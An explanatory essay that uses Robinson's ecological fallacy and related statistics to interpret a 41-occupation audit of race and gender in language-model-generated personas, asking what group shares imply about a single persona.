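# The ecological fallacy and averaging in demographic audits of language models: what shares over 41 occupations can say about individual personas

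## The 41-occupation audit and the question it raises

A demographic audit of a language model compares the people the model invents with real people. Researchers ask the model for thousands of fictional workers, such as nurses, truck drivers and chief executives. They calculate what percentage of the invented nurses, for example, are women, Black or Hispanic, compare those percentages with official labor statistics, and often average the differences over many occupations. The resulting figures describe groups, but many people who use these models see one invented worker at a time and may want to know what a group figure implies about that worker. Social scientists have long treated inferences from groups to their members as a source of error. One form of this error has been called the ecological fallacy since the 1950s, where "ecological" refers to figures for groups or areas.

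*Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (Van der Linden, Kumar et al., 2025) is a very large audit of this kind, covering four language models and 41 US occupations. The seven researchers, all at Santa Clara University in California, posted the study in October 2025 and published it in 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

### Personas and the people who use them

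A persona is a made-up individual who stands for a group of real people. The software designer Alan Cooper formalized the method in the 1990s. Designers interviewed and surveyed users, then wrote up a fictional one so that their team had a specific person to design for. A language model can write such a character in seconds, with or without data on real users. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 articles from 2022 to 2025, of which 41 used real user data, 26 used synthetic data and 14 used a mixture. The personas in the 41-occupation audit are made without user data. The model receives a job title and fills in the rest.

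(AI researchers also use "persona" for the character a chatbot plays, such as a helpful assistant. That is a different subject, and Amin and colleagues excluded it from their review.)

Product development was the most common setting in the review, with nine articles. Marketing had seven, civic or social projects seven, education six and healthcare five. More than half of the articles were spread across many less common settings, including finance, sustainability and accessibility design. In 17 articles, the persona was a chatbot that a designer could question. Nearly half of the articles reported no evaluation of their personas.

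People also use personas outside design. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes how marketing and consumer researchers use them as "silicon samples", cheap pools of simulated survey respondents. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes their use in generating data, including data that developers use to build other language models.

Whether a single persona matters depends on the use. Survey simulation is concerned with groups. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, targets the distribution of answers in a group. If 60 percent of real respondents and 60 percent of simulated ones say yes, it hardly matters which ones did. Even so, only 22 of the 63 persona studies that *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed explicitly discussed representativeness. Other researchers simulate particular living people from information about them,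 which *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) distinguishes from simulating populations. Researchers can check such a persona against the real person's choices, but they can't do this for an invented nurse, who has no real counterpart.

A design team that asks a model for one nurse gets one name, one ethnicity and one life story. So does a teacher who wants a profile for a class exercise, or a novelist who needs a minor character. These users see only one persona, so a sound distribution over 10,000 nurses is of little help if the one they received is a caricature. Van der Linden and colleagues have such users in mind when they suggest that persona tools show perhaps four to eight personas instead of a single answer.

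### How the audit works

The researchers picked 41 occupations to match earlier audits of image search, each employing at least 50,000 people in the United States. For every occupation, they sent each model the same instruction: "Generate a profile for: [career term] in the United States." The model had to answer in a structured format with seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The instruction included no request for balance or diversity.

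The four models were GPT-4 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 from Google, both American companies, DeepSeek V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Mistral-medium from the French company Mistral AI. Three of them generated 10,000 personas per occupation. DeepSeek generated 1,000 because its interface did not handle large batches efficiently. Each request was made in a separate context, so a model could not use the personas it had already generated to balance the demographic mix. The researchers kept the default randomness settings, as an ordinary customer might, and replaced malformed answers, which made up less than 1 percent of the total.

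This design yields 41 × 31,000, or 1,271,000 personas, but Van der Linden and colleagues report over 1.5 million and do not explain the difference. The difference does not affect the percentages, since each is calculated from the personas for a single occupation and model.

The audit compared the models' personas with the 2023 annual averages of the Current Population Survey, the household survey from which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the makeup of each occupation. It used only the categories in the BLS tables, which are men and women, and White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers. The occupation share is the percentage of a model's personas for one occupation that belong to a given group. The benchmark share is the same group's percentage among real workers in that occupation. The gap is the occupation share minus the benchmark share, in percentage points. For example,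 all four models made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic, and the gap was about +48 points, so the benchmark share must be around half.

The average gap is the mean of the gaps over the 41 occupations. Each occupation counts once in it, however many people work there, so it does not describe the American workforce as a whole. Across all four models van der Linden and colleagues report these average gaps:

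| Group | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| White | –31 |
| Black | –9 |
| Hispanic | +17 |
| Asian | +12 |

The four figures add up to –11 rather than zero, largely because the labor survey counts Hispanic origin separately from race, so its categories overlap. The effect of a gap also depends on the size of the group. A loss of nine points removes most of a group that makes up a tenth of an occupation, but only a small part of one that makes up four fifths. Van der Linden and colleagues make this point about Black workers, whose gap is smaller than that of White workers but removes a far larger share of their representation.

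The –31 for White workers, for example, is the average of 164 gaps, one for each pairing of a model with an occupation, and each gap summarizes 1,000 or 10,000 personas. The researchers also regressed occupation shares on benchmark shares. These regressions estimate the gap at a group's median benchmark share and show whether a model exaggerates the differences between occupations. The regression-based gap is a different quantity from the average gap, although both are in percentage points.

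The audit covers those versions of the models and that one instruction. Other audits elicit personas in other ways. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), for instance, looks for bias in the personas that models produce in creative brainstorming.

### Three errors that go by each other's names

Someone who reads "+17" and then considers a single Hispanic persona can make several kinds of mistake, and the literature does not consistently give them different names. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* gives "aggregation bias" as another name for the ecological fallacy. *Appendix F*, part of a textbook on research methods, uses "ecological fallacy" both for attributing a group's taste to one member (most people like Star Wars, so Sally does) and for mistakes about how two traits relate. These mistakes should have separate names because they require different corrections.

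The ecological fallacy, in its narrow sense, is inferring a relation between individuals' traits from a relation between group figures. *Issues to Consider Before Initiating a Project in Medical Geography* gives the example of regions where many people are tall and average salaries are higher. Tall people may not earn more, because the high salaries in those regions may go to short people. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used census data to show that the group and individual relations can have opposite signs. An audit might commit the fallacy by finding that a model writes more Hispanic personas for badly paid occupations and inferring that it assigns them lower salaries than their colleagues in the same job. Testing that inference requires looking at ethnicity and salary together for each persona.

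The fallacy of division is the mistake of attributing a property of a whole to one of its members. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst use a chair as an example in *The fallacies of composition and division*. If the chair is heavy, its lining need not be heavy. But if the chair is white, it seems fair to conclude that its legs are white, so inferring from whole to part is not always wrong. On their account, a property transfers between whole and part only if it involves no comparison with a standard and does not depend on how the parts fit together. Heaviness fails the first condition because "heavy" here means heavy for a chair.

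A percentage such as "60 percent Hispanic" can describe a set of nurses but not an individual nurse. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy* lists averages and medians among the things one can assert of a class collectively. People seldom apply the percentage itself to one nurse. They are more likely to infer from "the model's nurses are too often Hispanic" that "this nurse should not have been Hispanic", which treats the excess in the set as a defect in one of its members. More data would not make that inference valid, because it needs a different claim, such as one about probability.

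Aggregation can mislead even when nobody draws a conclusion about an individual, because a summary can hide or reverse the pattern in the underlying values. For example, a gap of +40 points in one occupation and a gap of –40 points in another average to zero, which hides both gaps. The remedy is to examine the gap in each occupation separately.

### Five things one might claim about a persona

Suppose a user asks one of the four models for a nurse and gets Elena Torres, a 34-year-old Hispanic woman with a salary of $82,000 and a paragraph about her childhood. (Elena is an invented example, not a persona from the audit.) The user then reads that Hispanic workers have an average gap of +17 and asks what this means for Elena. The question could be about any of five claims.

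1. What her label is. The claim is that Elena is Hispanic. It concerns one persona, and the ethnicity field settles it for anyone who has the profile. Somebody who knew only her occupation and the model would have to guess.

2. What the next persona will probably be. Here the claim is that another request for a nurse will probably bring another Hispanic one. This is a forecast about a persona that the model has not yet written. Its truth depends on how the model distributes labels within an occupation, and some models give nearly every persona in an occupation the same one.

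3. How two traits go together across personas. One might claim that the model gives Hispanic nurses lower salaries than Asian nurses, or makes them younger. Such a claim needs two traits and many personas. Elena can be a well-paid exception without making it false.

4. Why she has her label. The text the model learned from, later training by its developer, the words "in the United States" and the luck of one random draw are all candidates. Van der Linden and colleagues think that the agreement among the four models probably reflects shared training data and processes, but they cannot rule out a shared sensitivity to their single prompt. Even a settled explanation of that agreement would concern a pattern over many personas, and a user who asks why Elena is Hispanic is asking about one of them.

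5. Whether she is stereotyped or harmful. This is a judgment about what the profile contains and what somebody does with it. Van der Linden and colleagues hold that a departure from labor statistics can be harmful, neutral or beneficial depending on context, and that their measurements cannot decide which. Her biography may matter more here than her label, and Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, looked for stereotyping in the wording of 1,512 personas.

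Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. Elena may be Hispanic even though the model rarely writes Hispanic nurses. A persona's biography may be thoughtful or crude whether its label is the most common one in the occupation or an unexpected one.

### Where the individual records are, and where they are missing

Robinson observed that the sociologists of his day wanted to learn about individuals and used figures for areas only because they had no data on individuals. They knew how many immigrants lived in each area and how many people there could not read, but not how many immigrants could not read. The classic problem is difficult because that count is missing.

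The audit's records for the models list each persona's gender, ethnicity, age and salary together, so anyone who has them can count the Hispanic women among the nurses or compare salaries within one job. In an appendix, Van der Linden and colleagues compared men's and women's salaries within the same occupation and found a median difference of zero in all four models, whereas the BLS figures show men earning about $7,000 more. They chose to base most of their analysis on shares of one trait at a time, but the other combinations can still be examined in the same records.

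The BLS tables that the audit uses as its benchmark give the percentage of bus drivers who are women and the percentage who are Black, but not the percentage who are Black women. A researcher could easily count the Black women among a model's 10,000 bus driver personas, but those tables have no figure to compare with that count.

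## Why a relation between groups need not hold between individuals

For much of the last century, sociologists worked with tables that, like those of the BLS, did not show how many people had both of two traits. Robinson listed more than a dozen studies, on subjects from juvenile delinquency to how women vote, that relied on correlations between percentages for areas. He could check this practice because the 1930 census had also published some counts of people with both traits.

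### Two examples from the 1930 census

A correlation coefficient runs from –1 to +1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation. What Robinson called an individual correlation measures how closely two traits go together in persons, such as being Black or white and being literate or illiterate. An ecological correlation is computed from groups instead, for example by comparing each state's percentage of Black residents with its percentage of illiterate residents. Robinson computed both kinds for the 97 million Americans aged ten and over. He computed the ecological correlation twice, once for the 48 states and once for the nine divisions into which the Census Bureau grouped them.

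| Traits | Nine divisions | States | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and illiterate | +0.946 | +0.773 | +0.203 |
| Foreign-born and illiterate | –0.619 | –0.526 | +0.118 |

Race predicted illiteracy almost perfectly across the nine divisions but only weakly across individuals. Although the illiteracy rate in Robinson's counts was much higher for Black Americans (16.3 percent) than for white Americans (2.7 percent), about five out of six Black Americans could read and write, and 61 percent of the people who could not were white.

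For foreign birth, even the sign of the relation changes between states and individuals. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, yet 9.9 percent of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of people born in the country. This happened because immigrants had mostly settled in regions where the native-born population could read. Someone with only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

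The table's correlation of –0.526 between foreign birth and illiteracy over states should be –0.46. In 2011 the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The corrected figure is also negative, so the reversal still holds. In *Expeditie Robinson*, a Dutch essay on the history of Robinson's paper, Starmans (2018) calls the errors small and notes that nobody had spotted them before, despite the paper's many citations.

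Robinson did not use the phrase "ecological fallacy". Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes an article by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that credits the label to Hanan Selvin in 1958. Selvin was writing about Émile Durkheim's *Suicide*, which drew on the higher suicide rates of Protestant regions. Those rates don't establish that the Protestants in those regions were the ones killing themselves. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike had warned of the error before Robinson, in a 1939 article on the "fallacy of imputing correlations found for groups" to individuals. MacRae (1994), in *Socioeconomic deprivation and health and the ecological fallacy*, credits Robinson with the first formal explanation.

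### Why totals leave the cells open

Robinson's table for New England counts residents in four cells, which are Black and illiterate, Black and literate, white and illiterate, and white and literate. The table's margins are its row and column totals, which include 76,000 Black residents, 6,626,000 white residents, and 244,000 illiterate residents of either race. The two percentages used in the ecological correlation, 1.1 percent Black and 3.6 percent illiterate, come from the margins alone.

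Those percentages, and so New England's dot on the scatter plot, would be the same if all or none of the 76,000 Black residents had been able to read, as long as white residents made up the rest of the 244,000 people who could not. The true number of Black residents who could not read was 4,000. The margins do limit what the cells can be, and in some tables the limits are tight. But an ecological correlation depends only on the margins and an individual correlation depends on the cells, so Robinson concluded that the two need not correspond.

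This explains how group figures can be uninformative. For them to point in the wrong direction, something in the cells has to change along with the margins. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, illustrate this with two invented polling stations:

| | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men among eligible voters | 20% | 60% |
| Turnout, everyone | 70% | 40% |
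| Turnout, men | 75% | 50% |
| Turnout, women | 69% | 25% |

In each station, men vote more than women. But station 2 has more men and lower turnout among both sexes, so anyone who saw only each station's share of men and overall turnout would infer that men vote less.

Gnaldi and colleagues derive a general condition from this. Estimates from group figures are unbiased when the rate inside each category, such as turnout among men, is uncorrelated with the make-up of the groups. Men's turnout may differ from one polling station to the next, as long as the differences are unrelated to the mix of men and women on each station's roll.

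Nobody can check this condition from the group figures. When a researcher fits a regression line to them, the leftover errors are always uncorrelated with the input percentages, because the method chooses the line that way. This would be true even if men's turnout did depend on the number of men.

Gnaldi and colleagues could check this condition in the Italian city of Palermo, where they had records of who voted in the Democratic Party's 2012 primary election. The rolls listed the sex and age of 564,405 eligible voters in 593 polling stations. The researchers added up the records by station and applied three established methods for recovering individual behavior from such totals. All three gave estimates that differed substantially from the individual data. Turnout within each sex and age group was highly correlated with that group's relative size in the station, which violates the condition.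 Including the group sizes in the models did not remove the bias, and the researchers attribute this to sex and age being very poor predictors of who votes.

For the personas themselves, an auditor is in the position of someone who still has the Palermo records.

### Three correlations and one equation

Robinson also worked out exactly how the ecological and the individual correlation are related. The relation involves a third correlation, the one inside the groups, for example between race and illiteracy among New Englanders only. With the correlation over all persons on the left, his equation is:

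r = η_X · η_Y · r_e + √(1 – η_X²) · √(1 – η_Y²) · r_w

X and Y are the two traits. The other symbols are:

- r, the correlation between X and Y over all persons, ignoring which group they belong to.
- r_e, the ecological correlation, computed from the groups' percentages or averages, with each group weighted by its size.
- r_w, the correlation inside the groups, pooled over all of them. Robinson describes it as an average of the groups' own correlations, weighted by size.
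- η_X (eta), which measures how strongly trait X clusters by group. Its square is the proportion of the variance in X that lies between groups. It is 0 if X is equally common in every group and 1 if all members of a group are alike in X.
- η_Y, the same measure for trait Y.

The correlation over all persons therefore combines the correlation between groups and the correlation within them, weighted by how strongly the traits cluster by group. If the traits cluster only a little, even an ecological correlation of 0.946 adds little to the total. The two parts can also cancel each other. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study of infant mortality in US counties, gives an example with 16 invented people in four groups. The group averages on two variables correlate at 0.998, but within each group the people who score high on one variable score low on the other, and the correlation over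 all 16 people is –0.072.

The ecological and individual correlations agree, for traits that cluster imperfectly, when r_w = k · r, where

k = (1 – η_X · η_Y) / (√(1 – η_X²) · √(1 – η_Y²))

This k is never less than 1, because the square of its numerator exceeds the square of its denominator by (η_X – η_Y)², which cannot be negative. So the ecological and individual correlations can be equal only if the correlation within the groups is at least as strong as the correlation over everybody. Robinson thought this practically never happens. He reasoned that people in the same area are relatively alike, and that traits correlate less among people who are alike. He concluded that an ecological correlation is "almost certainly not equal" to the individual one.

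Robinson's own figures for immigrants show that his argument for this conclusion is too strong. If r is +0.118 and r_e is –0.619, the part between groups is negative, so r_w has to be larger than 0.118 to make up for it. Foreign birth and illiteracy therefore went together more closely within the nine divisions than in the country as a whole, which Robinson said does not occur. His warning still holds, because an ecological correlation with the wrong sign is a worse substitute for the individual one than a correlation that is merely too large. But his example rules out correcting group correlations simply by assuming they are too large and shrinking them a little.

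The equation also explains why the correlation rises from 0.773 over states to 0.946 over divisions, although both figures describe the same people. Merging states makes each unit more mixed, so η_X and η_Y fall, which raises r_e for a given individual correlation. The correlation inside the units also rises, which lowers r_e, but Robinson found that the fall in η_X and η_Y has the larger effect. In the same way, an auditor who merged the 41 occupations into ten sectors might find a much stronger relation between a sector's share of women and its average salary, even though no persona had changed.

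### Men's and women's salaries in the audit

The audit's comparison of men's and women's pay within an occupation measures the correlation inside the groups. In the FAccT version of *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report a median gap in men's favor of $7,592 in the BLS data, $0 in GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and $750 in Gemini. These figures come from the main text and differ slightly from the rounder ones in the appendix. For example, male software developers earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones according to the BLS, while three of the four models give men and women in that job identical salaries.

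The comparison covers only part of the audit. The BLS withholds earnings for small groups of workers, so only 25 of the 41 occupations have figures for both sexes. Of those, van der Linden and colleagues could use only the 11 to 24, depending on the model, for which the model had written both men and women. Some of these occupations could also have gaps even though the median is zero.

Within a job, the models mostly assign women and men the same pay, but average pay may still differ between the women and men among all of a model's personas. Suppose a model writes 100 clerks, 90 of them women, and 100 pilots, 10 of them women. Half of the clerks earn $25,000 and half $55,000, while half of the pilots earn $65,000 and half $95,000. In both jobs, these proportions are the same for women as for men. Across the two jobs, however, women earn $44,000 on average and men earn $76,000, because most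 of the women are clerks and most of the men are pilots.

| Invented personas | Women's average | Men's average | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clerks | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| 100 pilots | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| All 200 | $44,000 | $76,000 | $32,000 |

The gap of $32,000 arises entirely from who gets which job. In Robinson's equation, where X is being a woman and Y is salary, r_w is 0. The ecological correlation is –1, since two points always lie on a straight line, and both measures of clustering happen to be 0.8. The correlation over all 200 personas is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 × (–1) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0 = –0.64.

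A researcher who had only the two jobs' average salaries and shares of women might draw a line through those two points and extend it to a job with no women and a job with no men. The line would give an average salary of $85,000 for men and $35,000 for women, a gap of $50,000. Inferring this gap would be an ecological fallacy, because $50,000 is neither the gap within a job nor the gap over all personas. The condition in Gnaldi and colleagues fails here because women's average salary is far higher in the job that has few women.

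The pay gap within each job can also have the opposite sign from the gap across all personas. If every woman in the example got a raise of $10,000, women would earn $10,000 more than men in both jobs, but men would still earn $22,000 more on average across all 200 personas.

The gap within jobs and the gap over all personas matter for different uses. The $32,000 gap over all personas should worry somebody who uses them to simulate the incomes of a population, but somebody who asked for one clerk and got a woman has no reason to think that the model would have given a male clerk a higher income.

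In DeepSeek and Mistral, every persona in the typical occupation has the same gender. Gender therefore clusters almost perfectly by occupation, so η_X is close to 1 and the term containing r_w is close to zero. If salary also depends almost entirely on the job, the ecological correlation and the correlation over all personas are nearly equal. Robinson concluded that the two are almost certainly unequal in real populations, but this can fail for generated ones. The relation between a job's share of women and its average salary would then be a fair guide to the relation between gender and salary across all personas. It would still not show whether men and women are paid differently within a job, and that comparison is impossible where a model generates only women.

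The direction of the gap over all the audit's personas is hard to guess from the gender shares. Van der Linden and colleagues found that the models overrepresent women as housekeepers and childcare workers, but also as engineers, software developers and biologists, while men are most overrepresented as truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. Chief executives could determine the direction of the gap in average salaries. Their median salary is 132 percent above the BLS figure in GPT-4 and 1,425 percent above it, or about fifteen times as high, in Gemini. The gender a model gives chief executives could therefore affect the gap more than the genders it gives workers in several other jobs. Anyone can calculate the overall gap from the raw personas in the project's public repository. Robinson's equation would apply exactly to averages but only roughly to medians, which the audit uses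 for pay.

The audit does include an ecological correlation for salaries. Across occupations, the models' median salaries follow the BLS ranking moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.80, so a model usually gives higher salaries to jobs that pay better. This doesn't show that a given persona's salary is realistic, because a rank correlation ignores how large the differences are. The salaries Gemini gives chief executives are a good reason to doubt that individual salaries are realistic.

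### The case for studying groups

Many researchers took Robinson's warning about inference as a reason to distrust group-level data in general. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes an "individualistic primacy" in epidemiology, the belief that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth than associations between groups. According to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*, the term "ecological fallacy" is now used to express distrust of any measure for an area. Researchers list the fallacy as a limitation even when they have modeled individual outcomes and so cannot have committed it.

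Sharon Schwartz, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, objected in 1994 to treating the ecological fallacy as a problem only of group data. She accepted that correlations for groups and for individuals differ. But she argued that inferring from one level to another raises a problem of validity like others in research, and that studies of individuals have such problems too. If researchers blame only group data, they overlook errors in individual data and stop looking for causes of disease that only group-level variables can capture.

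*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalyzed Robinson's 1930 census data with a multilevel model, a regression that estimates differences between people and between states at the same time. It divided people into native-born whites, foreign-born whites and Black Americans, and recorded which states had Jim Crow laws segregating schools. The states' racial and immigrant make-up did not fully explain the differences in illiteracy between them. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the individual-level associations of race and nativity with illiteracy became considerably weaker. The segregation laws were strongly associated with illiteracy, most of all among Black residents.

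Robinson's tables show part of this for four of the nine divisions: New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central states and the Pacific coast. In these four combined, 4.1 percent of Black residents were illiterate. Subtracting them from the national totals gives a rate of 19.2 percent for Black residents of the other five divisions, which include the whole South. In the Middle Atlantic division, the rates for Black and white residents were almost the same, at 3.7 and 3.5 percent. The national correlation of 0.203 summarizes the counts correctly, but it would be badly wrong to assume that race and illiteracy are related in the same way everywhere. Subramanian and colleagues call this mistake the individualistic fallacy.

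Subramanian and colleagues did not find fault with Robinson's calculations, which Subramanian called "flawless" in a Harvard Medical School article about the reanalysis. They disagree with him about what to do next, since Robinson hoped that sociologists would turn to correlations between the properties of individuals. His figures came from page 1219 of the census report, which broke down illiteracy by race and state two pages later. Subramanian and colleagues also connect the success of Robinson's paper with the individualism of American social science in the early Cold War, which may well explain its reception but has no bearing on whether its argument is sound.

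States with segregation laws were also poorer and more rural, so a single census cannot isolate the laws' effects. The more general point needs less evidence. Gnaldi and colleagues note in discussing the reanalysis that the strength of an association between individuals can depend on the researcher's model, so it may not be the objective quantity Robinson took it for.

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh gave an example in which both the group and individual levels matter. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in regions with more Black residents. According to surveys after the election, Black voters were less likely than others to vote for him. White voters must therefore have been more inclined to support him where more of their neighbors were Black. It would be an ecological fallacy to infer from the regional figures that Black people voted for Wallace,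 but discarding those figures would hide the pattern among white voters. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* takes a similar position, that causes ultimately act on individuals but can include the characteristics of a group.

### Underrepresentation belongs to sets

Underrepresentation is a good test of how much of this defense carries over to personas, because the audit found it for White and Black workers and no single persona can have it. In the audit's terms, a model underrepresents a group in an occupation when the group's occupation share is smaller than its benchmark share. Applying this definition to a single persona gives absurd results. If a tenth of the real workers in an occupation are Black, a single persona gives a gap for Black workers of –10 points if it isn't Black and +90 points if it is. No persona could give a gap of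 zero, and a model that matched the benchmark perfectly would still produce a gap of –10 points nine times out of ten.

An auditor already has every persona's label and calculates the share because the question is about the whole set. Robinson's premise that researchers use group figures because they lack individual ones therefore does not apply to these audits. They fit well with Schwartz's claim that group-level facts can be worth studying for their own sake.

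The individualistic fallacy also has a counterpart here. BLS data imply that roughly 33 percent of cooks have more than one of the audit's labels, mostly Hispanic together with a race, but all four models give more than one label to effectively none of their cooks. A reviewer who checks a model's profiles of cooks for mistakes one at a time could approve a thousand in a row, because a cook with one label is not unusual, and never notice that cooks with more than one label are missing.

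Part of the defense of group-level study does not transfer to personas. A state's school segregation law changes what happens to the people who live there, whereas a percentage of personas is only a count of labels and has no effect on the personas it counts. Each request had its own context, so the other 9,999 nurses could not influence the one a user sees. The model and the job title are closer to Robinson's states, because they are the conditions under which each persona is generated. Changing the model can make a large difference. In the audit's regressions, the shift for White workers at the median occupation was –17.7 points for DeepSeek and –44.3 points for Gemini.

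It also matters which set of personas is meant, since every persona belongs to several. GPT-4 writes almost no Black workers in many occupations, but it does write Black bus drivers and security guards. A Black bus driver from GPT-4 therefore belongs to the set of bus drivers, which includes Black workers, and to a larger set from which they are largely absent. The persona's profile is the same in both, so we can't say whether it is part of an underrepresentation without naming the set and the benchmark.

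A set of profiles can exist even if nobody sees all of it. Gemini makes 99.9 percent of its housekeepers Hispanic. If 10,000 people each ask it for one housekeeper, about ten will get someone who is not Hispanic, and nobody can tell from their one profile how lopsided the whole set is.

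## What an occupation's share says about a single persona

If Gemini makes 99.9 percent of its housekeepers Hispanic, another request with the same prompt and settings has about a 99.9 percent chance of returning a Hispanic housekeeper. But a user who sees only one profile cannot tell how lopsided the whole set is.

This forecast is not an ecological fallacy, because it concerns one label rather than a relation between two traits. Each persona in the audit came from a separate request with the same wording, so the researchers in effect repeated one random process thousands of times. Apart from sampling error, the occupation's share is the probability that any one run produces the label.

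### Guessing the next persona

Someone who knows only the model and the occupation can best guess a persona's label by always choosing the most common one, because a guess of "woman" is right as often as the model writes women for that occupation. The success rate of this strategy is the top-1 share, which is the share of the most common label among a model's personas for one occupation. Varying the guesses cannot help, because some would be rarer labels.

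Van der Linden and colleagues added top-1 shares to the FAccT version of their audit. These are the medians over the 41 occupations:

| Model | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mistral | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The researchers call a model's behavior modal when it gives nearly every persona in an occupation the same label, and distributional when it spreads the personas over several groups. All four models are mostly modal for gender. For race, DeepSeek is strongly modal and Gemini is the most distributional.

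The median share across occupations can be far from the share in a particular one, so a user who wants to predict a persona's gender or race needs the share for its occupation. GPT-4 gave more than 90 percent of its personas the same gender in 31 occupations, and a guess is less reliable in the other ten. Gemini did so in only 20 occupations. For race, one label covered more than 80 percent of the personas in 26 occupations each for DeepSeek and Mistral, and in 19 for GPT-4. Gemini's median for race is low, but it made 96 percent of its cooks and nearly all of its housekeepers Hispanic.

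The top-1 share ignores how the remaining personas divide among the other labels. Shannon entropy, which the audit also reports, takes every label into account:

H = –Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of label i. Entropy is 0 when all personas have the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. The maximum is 1 for two genders and 2 for four racial and ethnic groups. Real occupations have a mean gender entropy of 0.66, equivalent to a split of about 83 to 17. The models' means range from 0.15 for Mistral (about 98 to 2) to 0.45 for Gemini (about 91 to 9).

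For race, mean entropy is 1.31 in the labor statistics, 1.26 in Gemini, and between 0.62 and 0.83 in GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral. The comparison is approximate because the survey's categories overlap. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, so it stays the same if two groups swap shares. Gemini spreads its personas across races about as widely as the real workforce, yet the audit's regressions show a larger shortfall of White workers for Gemini than for any other model.

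With modal generation, it is nearly safe to infer a single persona's label from the set. If every nurse in a set is a woman, any nurse taken from it is a woman too. The inference fails for one persona in a thousand when the share is 99.9 percent, but for 38 in a hundred at Gemini's median share for race. It applies only to the label, so a user who knows that DeepSeek makes everyone in some job a woman still knows nothing about the next persona's salary or life story.

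High top-1 shares also weaken van der Linden and colleagues' remedy of showing users four to eight personas. If 99 percent of a model's personas for a job have the same gender, eight separate requests will return eight people of that gender about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸). With a top-1 share of 0.62, all eight would have the most common label only about 2 percent of the time. Repeating the request is therefore not enough to get varied personas from a model with high top-1 shares. A tool could instead ask for all eight at once, so that the model can vary them.

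A guess about a persona's gender should come from the model's own shares, because the makeup of the real occupation can be a poor guide. In 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs (16 percent), most personas had the gender that is in the minority among real workers. In 20 of those pairs, the personas were mostly women and the workers mostly men, and in the other seven it was the other way around.

Women make up 23 percent of real chefs but 59 to 100 percent of chef personas, depending on which of the four models generated them. Three of the models also made most chemists and most doctors women, compared with 36 and 46 percent in the labor statistics. Gemini reversed the majority gender in ten occupations, the most of any model. It made 78 percent of its engineers and 85 percent of its software developers women, although the real figures are 15 and 20 percent. Guessing from the labor statistics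 that a Gemini software developer is a man would therefore be wrong 85 percent of the time.

### What newer models do

A forecast of this kind applies only while the model is available, and according to van der Linden and colleagues, providers have already retired some of the versions in the audit. Three other studies from 2026 give an idea of how newer or different models behave.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six frontier models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, 77 to 100 percent of the characters were women, compared with 33 percent of real chief executives. For every model, a guess that a given character was a woman would have been right at least 77 percent of the time. The researchers tested six roles, including CEO, in 12 geographic settings, with 51,840 generated texts in total.

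*When LLMs Imagine People* covers 12 models, which produced 10,000 personas each. The researchers requested 20 diverse profiles at a time and let the models choose the occupations. The study uses Cramér's V, which measures how closely two traits go together. For gender and occupation, V is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if occupation completely determines gender. The researchers then rescaled V so that any value above 1 counts as a very strong association.

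| Model | Gender and occupation | Ethnicity and occupation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 1.07 | 1.37 |

In this series, occupation predicted a persona's gender better with each release. Its association with ethnicity weakened in GPT-4o, then grew stronger than it had been before that release. These scores can't be converted into top-1 shares, partly because the researchers merged jobs into broad categories, but they give no reason to expect newer models to be less predictable.

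Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the preference for women comes from safety measures that overcorrect in some models. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, were able to examine the preference's origin in OLMo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released a version from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to continue text. The next three versions add training on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally on tasks that a program can check.

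Gadhia and colleagues asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. They collected 9,600 stories, and another language model classified each main character as male, female or neither. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first of the three later stages, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model made half of an occupation's characters women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76 percent.

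Later training therefore pushed OLMo 3 toward writing more women, as the overcorrection theory predicts. But in a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the base model already wrote more women than the labor statistics show in nearly all of them, so safety training can't be the whole explanation. The example answers did not explain the first increase either. Words for women were only 7.7 percent more common in them than words for men, and when they mentioned the 15 occupations, they mostly referred to men.

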